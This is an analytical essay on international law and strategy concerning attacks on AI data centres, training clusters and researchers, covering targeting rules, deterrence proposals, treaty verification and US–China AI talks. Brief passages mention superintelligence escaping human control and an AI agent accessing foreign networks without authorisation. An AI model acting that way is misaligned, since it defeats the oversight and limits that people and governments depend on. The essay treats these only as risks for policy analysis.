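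Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* concludes that a data centre does not become a lawful target merely because a developer once trained a military model there. The site must be in military use now or have a planned military use. An enemy that wanted to attack AI research would therefore have to justify the attack by the site's future use, and specialists disagree about how much evidence that requires.

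According to the military law scholar Michael Schmitt in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Just Security, July 2026), a commander needs reliable evidence that the enemy will use a civilian object for military purposes. The mere possibility of converting it is not enough. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach at West Point, go further in *Dual-Purpose Objects* (Lieber Institute, 2026). They argue that a contract for military use can be sufficient evidence, and that computers with exceptionally high processing power might qualify as lawful targets before any armed force has used them.

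Several leading American AI developers have had defence contracts, and every large training cluster has exceptional processing power. Alcala and Nasu's reading would therefore let an enemy make a case for attacking most of the biggest sites on the first day of a war. They warn against presuming that any data centre is a target, but Schmitt's standard still seems better. Almost any modern cluster could run military software, so a test based on that capability would protect very few sites.

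They also disagree about backups. Alcala and Nasu think destroying a server may offer no definite advantage if the enemy keeps the same information elsewhere. Just Security's analysis of the Gulf strikes holds that the advantage is smaller but still definite. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says the assessment must ignore backups. A company that keeps copies of its data at several sites might therefore gain legal protection for all of them or none, depending on which view is applied.

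An attacker that doubts whether an object is a military target must treat it as civilian. This is a serious problem for Iran, whose media said it had struck Amazon's sites to find out what part they played in enemy operations, because an attacker has to establish that before it attacks. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Opinio Juris, 2026) calls the strikes likely war crimes. Just Security is more cautious, because nobody outside the governments and companies involved knows whether any armed force was using the buildings. If no armed force was using them or was almost certain to use them later, the strikes were illegal attacks on civilian objects.

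### Sites that serve soldiers and civilians

A data centre can be a military objective even if it runs only one military system among thousands of civilian ones. Most lawyers treat the whole building as the objective. A minority, including Schmitt, think the civilian part keeps its protection if the attacker can identify the military part and hit it alone. Both groups agree that on a campus of separate buildings, an attacker may target only those in military use.

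The attacker must also judge each facility separately, even when one company owns several. If one Amazon building serves an army, that does not make Amazon's other buildings targets. Iran ignored this rule when it listed 18 companies whose operations it might attack. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* finds the same fault in Ukraine's campaign against Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer. Ukraine said that two of the company's warehouses supplied drone parts, but it also announced an operation against the company's payment systems and call centres, which had nothing to do with drones.

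Under the rule of proportionality, even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In 2024 judges at the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two senior Russian officials over strikes on Ukraine's power grid. According to The Independent's *Ukraine says Russia is illegally targeting the power grid*, the judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the expected harm was clearly excessive, even where installations may have been military objectives. Russia does not accept the court's jurisdiction.

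Governments disagree about which harm to count when a shared data centre is attacked. The United States and Israel treat a building that qualifies as a military objective as a single target, so they would not count the civilian servers destroyed inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would count them. On either view, an attacker must count injuries to people inside or nearby, and physical harm that foreseeably follows when services fail. That includes the deaths of patients whose hospital loses its records, but not customers losing access to their bank accounts for a day, unless this leads to something worse, such as hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of a working system counts when nobody is hurt, or whether data is an "object" whose deletion is damage in itself.

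These gaps matter more for AI than they did for power stations. The most serious consequence of a strike might be the permanent loss of a company's model or a university's data, but on the narrower view only the ruined equipment would count. The same uncertainty affects wartime cyber operations. CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, from a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, notes disagreement over whether merely manipulating data is an "attack" to which the targeting rules apply, so an enemy that corrupted a civilian training set might claim that it had not carried out an attack.

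### Economic targets

The United States interprets military objectives to include things that sustain a war, such as oil exports that pay for it. Most states and commentators reject this, because nearly every business contributes something to a wartime economy. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* describes how Ukraine's strikes on Russian refineries have revived the argument. A refinery that fuels an army is a target on either view, so the dispute concerns plants that contribute only money to the war.

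American AI companies would be more exposed to attack if other governments adopted the American view. An Iranian lawyer, for example, could argue that the companies' revenue helps pay for American wars. The link would be weak, since a data centre's income passes through markets, taxes and budgets before any of it pays for weapons. Under the majority view, the argument fails completely. Frightening investors or pushing a government towards negotiations is not a military advantage, although the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission made this less clear by calling effective pressure to end a war an evident military advantage.

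### Precautions

An attacker has to take all feasible steps to check its target and reduce civilian harm. It might have to disable a military system through the network, or strike when few people are at work, if it could do so. Data centres are unusually hard to check because operators rarely reveal which services a building hosts.

The defending side also has duties. At its most basic, the rule obliges a state to keep military installations away from civilians, as *Taking Care Against the Computer* (McKenzie and Massingham, 2021) explains. Just Security suggests separate military facilities, separate buildings on shared sites or, failing that, keeping military work out of data centres that support hospitals and banks. South Korea built a dedicated defence data centre, so a North Korean attack on it did not affect civilian services. Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained modular data centres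 that can serve the same purpose.

These steps are required only where feasible, and Israel has argued that commercial clouds give it abilities its own facilities cannot match. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) stresses that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine how much danger civilians face, because moving a military system after a war has begun may be impractical. A government that puts its targeting software on the same servers as its hospitals' systems makes those servers a more likely target, but the attacker is still bound by its own obligations.

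### The Russian and Ukrainian justifications

Russia claimed that the data centres it struck were used by the Ukrainian army or military intelligence, which is the kind of justification the law requires. If the claim was true, the sites could have been military objectives, but Russia has published no evidence that would let anyone check. *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine’s Military Command* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a retired colonel who also gave reasons that the law does not recognise, including the effect on Ukraine's approach to negotiations.

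Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, replied that the infrastructure carried warnings of incoming missiles and was "not a military target", according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*. A site that carries such warnings can still lose its protection from attack if an army also uses it. But an attacker should expect people to die because they were not warned, and those expected deaths weigh heavily in judging whether the attack is proportionate.

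Ukraine's own public justification was legally weaker. Zelensky and the official who spoke to Politico described retaliation, and neither explained what the Yandex or Sberbank sites were contributing to Russian military action. The reported aim of disrupting military planning and communications could justify the strikes if Russia's armed forces used those buildings. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI told Politico that the attacks probably broke international humanitarian law, according to Antena 3. Zelensky also suggested that the strikes had quietened Russian bots, but experts cited in EuroZprávy.cz's *Je to ještě legitimní cíl?* say that hosting propaganda bots is not enough to make a data centre a lawful target.

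The unfinished Sberbank site could have qualified as a military objective only by its purpose, meaning its intended future use. On Schmitt's standard, Ukraine would have needed reliable evidence that the Russian armed forces were going to use it. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines both governments' justifications and the wider legal questions that the strikes raise.

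A reprisal is an otherwise illegal act meant to force an enemy to stop breaking the law. Russia and Ukraine cannot use this defence for attacks on civilian objects, because both have joined Additional Protocol I, which prohibits such reprisals. For states outside the Protocol, such as Iran and the United States, customary law may allow them in narrow circumstances, but Just Security's primer lists strict conditions. The victim state must first demand that the violations stop, give a warning and try other means. Its response must be proportionate, approved at a very senior level and directed only at the state responsible. Iran's July strike on Amazon's site in Bahrain, which the Revolutionary Guard called revenge for an American attack, would be very hard to justify under these conditions, because the site was American-owned but not in the United States.

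Before September, fear of retaliation may have protected data centres better than the law did. The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* quotes a pro-war Russian blogger as saying that both sides had informally treated data centres as off limits until Moscow attacked them.

### Whether an enemy may target AI researchers

Civilians are protected from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and then only while they do so. The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction. It must cause that harm directly, in one step. It must also be specifically designed to support one side by harming the other, whatever the person's private motives.

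An AI researcher who improves a model that an army may use next year does not meet the second condition, because others still have to finish the model, put it into a military system and use it in an operation. The American military's manual likewise says that working in a distant munitions factory is not direct participation. An engineer who adjusts a targeting model during an operation, so that it can find that day's targets, probably is participating directly and could lawfully be attacked while doing so. A researcher who belongs to the armed forces is a combatant and has no civilian protection from attack, even in a laboratory.

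Some of the experts the ICRC consulted for its guidance doubted whether a civilian scientist should stay protected if their expertise might decide the war. They were thinking of the nuclear scientists of the Second World War. The ICRC did not adopt this view, but a government that expected superintelligence to be decisive could easily apply it to a rival's best researchers. The argument would be dangerous, because it makes protection depend on how important someone's knowledge is rather than on what they are doing. The Israeli source who called every link in Iran's nuclear production chain a target went further.

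Researchers working inside a data centre that has become a military objective remain civilians, and the attacker must count their expected deaths when it judges proportionality. Outside a war, the exception that allows attacks on civilians who directly participate in hostilities does not apply, and human rights law prohibits a state from killing a foreign researcher to slow a programme.

### The Red Cross's recent work

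The ICRC cannot enforce the law of war, but its interpretations influence armed forces and courts. On 8 October 2026, the day of the first Ukrainian strike on Yandex, it published *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on AI and cyber operations in armed conflict. In November its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. On 3 December the ICRC published *The protection of civilian critical infrastructure from ICT threats during armed conflict* (2026), which concerns cyber threats rather than bombs.

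The ICRC's position on power supplies suggests how it would treat commercial clouds. It regards the parts of an energy system that provide essential services to civilians as civilian objects in principle, protected from direct attack, reprisals and incidental harm. This protection is a presumption rather than immunity, because "in principle" leaves room for the two-part test.

### A peacetime strike on a training cluster

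Suppose China, at peace with the United States, fires missiles at an American cluster where a company is training its next model. The company has no military customers. China says the model will soon give the United States decisive power.

The strike would violate the UN Charter. The United States has not attacked China or committed itself to doing so, and a forecast of what an unfinished model might make possible is not an imminent attack. The United States could respond with force, but only as much as was necessary and proportionate to defend itself.

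The missiles would also start an armed conflict, so the law of war would apply to the strike. China would have to show that the cluster was a military objective. Because the cluster had no military use or contract, China could rely only on the machines' processing power and on suspicion about where the model would end up. That argument might be tenable on Alcala and Nasu's reading, but not on Schmitt's. Even if China had solid intelligence that the Pentagon was about to take over the cluster, the strike would be an illegal use of force.

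If China instead made the training run fail without damaging the equipment, its legal position would be much better. The operation might well be unlawful interference, but the United States would have trouble justifying a military response. A state determined to act therefore has a strong legal reason to prefer covert sabotage.

### A wartime strike on a cloud site

Now suppose the two countries are already at war over Taiwan. An American cloud site has three separate buildings. In one, a tenth of the servers run a model that selects targets for American forces, and the rest serve a hospital network and several thousand businesses. The other two buildings serve only civilian customers.

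China could treat the first building as a military objective but could not lawfully attack the other two. Before attacking the first, it would have to estimate the military advantage. If the Americans could move the targeting model to another region within an hour, destroying the building would gain China about an hour, which might matter a lot just before an assault but very little on an ordinary night.

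China would have to weigh the expected civilian harm against this military advantage. The American view would let it ignore the loss of the nine-tenths of the servers that had no military use, but the ICRC's view would not. Under either view, it would have to consider harm to the night shift and to any patients likely to die if the hospitals lost their systems. Good backups would reduce the harm to patients, but if the targeting model was also backed up, the military advantage would be smaller too. If a cyber operation could stop the model for the same hour and spare the hospitals, China would have to use that instead.

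The same building might also be training a commercial model that China feared more than anything else on the site. Delaying that model would count as a military advantage only if the American armed forces were going to use it. Otherwise, slowing a rival's AI progress could not justify any additional civilian deaths.

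## Restraint, resilience and verification

International law forbids most of the attacks a government might consider out of fear of a rival's AI, but it does not reduce that fear. Several proposals are meant to do so, or to make an attack less useful.

### Promises of restraint

Mazarr, who thinks Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is neither credible nor stable, proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes to slow progress. The American government would write this commitment into its doctrine and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate other countries. It would also watch China's progress closely, keep investing so that it did not fall far behind, and prepare American society for attacks that use AI.

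Mazarr argues, in part, that threats of preventive war address the wrong danger. He expects a series of separate harms, such as a terrorist designing a pathogen or a developer losing control of a system. Most of the deliberate attacks would come from someone other than the rival government, so threatening its data centres would not prevent them. The argument is weaker for a loss of control inside a rival's laboratory, which an attack might conceivably stop.

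The promise would have to cover covert sabotage as well as missile strikes to reassure a rival, since sabotage is more likely. The leading country would also have to promise not to exploit its lead, which raises the commitment problem. Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He sees them as a baseline for other measures, such as cooperation against AI-assisted bioterrorism.

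The promise is weakest when one side sees a sudden breakthrough coming and expects to lose, a situation Mazarr thinks unlikely. He acknowledges that such a breakthrough could change how both governments behave. His proposal also depends on good intelligence, but a laboratory that found a spy on its network might think the spy was preparing for sabotage.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller writes that governments judge their rivals by actions more than words. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. A supply of American chips that Washington could cut off after an attack would be such a reward, but it would also speed up China's AI development.

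### Preparing to live with a rival's lead

The AGI Rideout strategy that Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026 does not depend on a promise from China. The name recalls nuclear strategy, in which a country that can "ride out" a first strike and still retaliate does not need to fire as soon as its radar shows missiles coming.

Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. The United States could then tolerate a rival's lead for a while, and the rival would gain less by attacking.

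The simple model of preventive war gives a rough idea of how much resilience would be enough. Suppose a state has a 50% chance of winning a limited war today and a chance q of winning one next year, with the same costs and discount factor as before. It has no reason to fight now if 0.8(0.5 − 0.9q) is at most 0.1, which holds when q is at least 0.417. The state can therefore be somewhat weaker than its rival next year and still have no reason to fight now, as long as its chance of winning doesn't fall below about 42%.

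Resilience is also less threatening than most military preparations, because spare data centres and backup copies cannot be used to attack anyone. But Mueller points out that owners pay most of the cost in advance, and that private companies may refuse to give up efficiency to guard against a danger they doubt. An attacker can also target whichever weak point remains. An attack that is unlikely to succeed can still be tempting if it costs almost nothing, as some cyber operations do.

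Rideout depends on being able to survive the rival's lead. Spare data centres would be little help if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power or escape human control. The strategy therefore makes most sense to people who agree with Fearon that AGI will not overcome nuclear deterrence, and much less to those who share the fears behind MAIM.

### A pledge not to attack AI facilities

For more than three decades, India and Pakistan have had an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Pakistan had feared an Indian air raid on its enrichment plant at Kahuta since the early 1980s. On 31 December 1988, prime ministers Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto signed the agreement, which bars each country from taking any action, directly or indirectly, aimed at destroying or damaging the other's installations. It covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, fuel factories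 and stores of radioactive material.

Every 1 January since 1992, each government has given the other a list of its installations with their latitude and longitude. The January 2026 exchange took place less than eight months after the two countries had fought each other with aircraft, missiles and drones.

The agreement provides for no inspectors or penalties, and the lists are secret. Each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. The yearly exchange is still useful, because a government that stopped sending its list would alarm its neighbour.

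Neither country is known to have attacked a listed site, but the agreement may be only part of the reason. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and bombing a working reactor could spread radioactive material across the border. An attack on a data centre carries no such risk for the attacker.

An American–Chinese pledge not to attack each other's data centres could list every site above, say, 100 megawatts. Satellites can already find most of these, so the lists would reveal little. The wording of the pledge would be more difficult. A ban on "damage" might not cover an attack that spoils a training run but leaves every chip intact. If the pledge also applied in wartime, it would protect any military system inside a listed site, so governments would be tempted to put their targeting software there.

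The main weakness of such a pledge is that a victim of covert sabotage would have trouble proving that the other side was responsible. The pledge would do more to prevent missile strikes, which neither country is likely to launch in peacetime anyway. It would also demand more restraint than the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan, which had each accepted, however reluctantly, that the other would continue its nuclear programme. Under the pledge, a government would have to promise to leave its rival's AI research alone even if it thought the rival was about to build superintelligence.

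### Limits backed by force

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to stop the development of artificial superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and would require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so new training runs of that size would be banned. Any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

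Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need about four years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. The 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 could in theory reach it in under half an hour. Other countries would have very little time to react if the owner of a site that size cheated.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods let developers achieve more with the same number of calculations. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing needed for a given level of ability has been falling threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run too small to require monitoring could match one that uses 10²⁴ calculations today.

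Article XII of the treaty lets members act against a state or other actor, whether or not it has joined the treaty, when there is credible evidence that it is breaking the treaty's limits to develop superintelligence or imminently intends to. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member may sabotage the project through computer networks, intercept or seize its chips, disable the facilities that support it, or destroy the hardware by military force.

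An attack under the treaty must be necessary and proportionate, and must end once the threat has gone. The attacker must explain publicly what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It may not use the treaty as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. Other members agree not to retaliate. A country can leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large AI chip clusters. If it later pursues superintelligence, members may still attack it.

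Both MAIM and MIRI's draft rely on the threat of sabotage, but MIRI's draft adds common limits and inspectors. These would make a state less likely to be attacked for something it did not know its rivals considered intolerable.

The draft is least convincing for a dispute between its two leading members. The council that runs the treaty would initially consist only of the United States and China, and could order a special inspection of a suspected site only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. But a member could attack without the council's consent, because the council reviews the attack afterwards. An American government that failed to get an inspection could turn to sabotage or missiles. China would have promised not to retaliate if the attack met the treaty's conditions, but it would be unlikely to keep that promise.

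*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a superintelligence treaty may not need military enforcement. If political leaders understood that a race endangered them all, fear of the conflict that racing would cause might be enough to make them comply. Scher and colleagues want force to be available against leaders who wrongly think that superintelligence would benefit them. Both positions could be right, since that fear could be enough for governments that agreed about the danger without stopping a government that disagreed.

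### How inspectors could check compliance

No single method can show that a country is obeying limits on AI development. Scher and colleagues assessed the main methods in late 2025 and wrote that research on AI verification was at an early stage. No two rival states are publicly known to have tested a complete verification system since then.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness in late 2026 |
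|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | New chips that never reach a declared site | Smuggled or hidden older chips | Feasible for most new chips, but no international register exists |
| Satellite images and outside power data | Large sites and new construction | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | In use |
| Inspectors on site | Undeclared equipment and altered connections | Sites they don't know about | Nuclear inspections offer a model, but AI has no inspectorate |
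| Power, heat and network sensors | Patterns typical of training | Training that resembles ordinary use | Sensors exist; reliability against a cheating state is unproven |
| Repeating declared work | False reports of what the chips computed | Work on undeclared chips | Still a research problem |
| Checks built into chips | Forbidden computations | Activity on chips whose owner has bypassed the checks | Not secure enough to rely on alone |

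An inventory of AI chips would begin at the few factories that make advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory, where inspectors could count new chips and track them to a declared data centre. Older chips would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Smuggling makes China's existing stock especially hard to count.

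At a declared site, inspectors would want to know whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. With the methods of 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than running a model did. Inspectors could therefore insist on slow network cables, which would let the owner serve customers but not train a large model. Better methods of distributed training would weaken this check. The owner could also declare what each group of chips had computed, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the work and compare the results.

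Checks built into the chips might eventually replace many inspection visits. They could limit what a chip does or let the treaty's council switch it off remotely. Scher and colleagues think current versions probably contain security flaws that would let an owner bypass them, so until the checks improve, they would require chips to be either monitored continuously on site or kept switched off.

Research on better algorithms leaves little physical evidence, so the draft relies on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers to detect forbidden work. Members would offer whistleblowers asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this approach plausible. But a small group with ordinary computers could escape notice.

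One part of verification has become harder since they wrote. They considered it much easier to detect the training of a new model than to check that an existing one was not doing forbidden research. In August 2025 the difficulty of checking existing models seemed tolerable, because those models did not obviously contribute much to such research. A year later, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research. Inspectors would now need to know what the models were working on, which is much more sensitive information than the number of chips.

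### What an inspection gives away

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why governments often refuse inspections even when both sides would save money by limiting their weapons. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. They find evidence of this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars and in the Cold War.

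Suppose Chinese inspectors visit an American campus where a company trains its largest models. They want to confirm that the site has no more chips than its owner declared and that none is being used for forbidden work.

| What the inspectors examine | What China learns about compliance | What else China learns |
|---|---|---|
| Number and layout of chips | Whether the site is as large as declared | Which buildings matter most |
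| Power and cooling | Whether hidden chips are running | What the site cannot operate without |
| Network connections | Whether the chips can train a large model | How the company's systems fit together |
| Records of computations | Whether a run exceeded the limit | Training methods worth stealing |

China would already know from satellite images where the campus was, so the inspection would mainly reveal what satellites cannot see. China needs a minimum amount of this information before it will trust the American declaration, but the more the United States discloses, the easier a later attack becomes. They can agree only if China needs less information than the United States can safely reveal.

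Careful rules can make inspections easier for rival states to accept. Under MIRI's draft agreement, both the inspected country and the one requesting a special inspection would approve the inspectors, and inspections of sensitive sites could rely more on automated checks. A sealed device might report only whether a training run had exceeded the limit. The United States would still worry that the device contained a hidden transmitter, and China would worry that the Americans had tampered with it.

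Resilience can also help, because a company that could move its training elsewhere would lose less by revealing the layout of one site. Concealment has the opposite effect, because every hidden site makes the declared ones less reassuring. Mazarr recommends transparency but also hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, so his recommendations partly conflict. Mueller says that a country cannot maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures a rival.

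*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can make an agreement easier to monitor, but can also make espionage more effective. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability. States may have no similar reason for restraint if they think the winner of an AI race will gain a lasting monopoly.

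Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, consider the verification problem almost insoluble for AI models and say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. International inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about the country's conventional forces. But many civilian and military uses of AI look the same, so useful checks could expose algorithms, training data, plans for using the models and business secrets.

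One proposal is for an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Military systems might run on separate hardware and isolated networks or carry technical markers that civilian ones lack. Companies could join to win government contracts and keep access to profitable markets.

Separate military sites would make it easier for an enemy to spare hospitals and businesses in a war. The cartel would do much less to prevent preventive attacks, because a rival may fear a commercial laboratory's next model, and marking that model as civilian would not reduce the fear.

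### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have so far agreed only to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House announced the talks as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. China announced the same arrangements as an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American title does not mean the talks are limited to systems far beyond human ability.

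A channel for reporting AI incidents could help if one country's AI system accidentally broke into the other's networks and the intrusion looked like a deliberate attack. The two governments would need to agree on which incidents to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to online systems in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. A quiet intrusion into a government network might trigger a warning under Triolo's suggestion but fall outside the focus Chan expects, even though it could greatly increase suspicion.

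Triolo says each country would first have to make its big AI companies report serious incidents, because a government can pass on only what it knows. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI did not come forward until five days after the victim announced the attack.

Beijing might also doubt an American warning that an intrusion was an accident. To be convincing, the warning might need to include technical details that reveal what the model can do. Triolo thinks that the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

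In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were establishing the channel, which suggests it was not yet working. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The governments had planned a further exchange that month, but it is unclear whether it took place.

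Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, cooperation on AI would increase, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Days earlier, the US had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and China had threatened countermeasures. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

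Bessent later told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Even if both governments keep to it, a human can still order an attack on a data centre.

Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. That makes a treaty like MIRI's very unlikely while he is president. A pledge not to attack data centres might be easier for him to accept, because it would not restrict what American companies could build.
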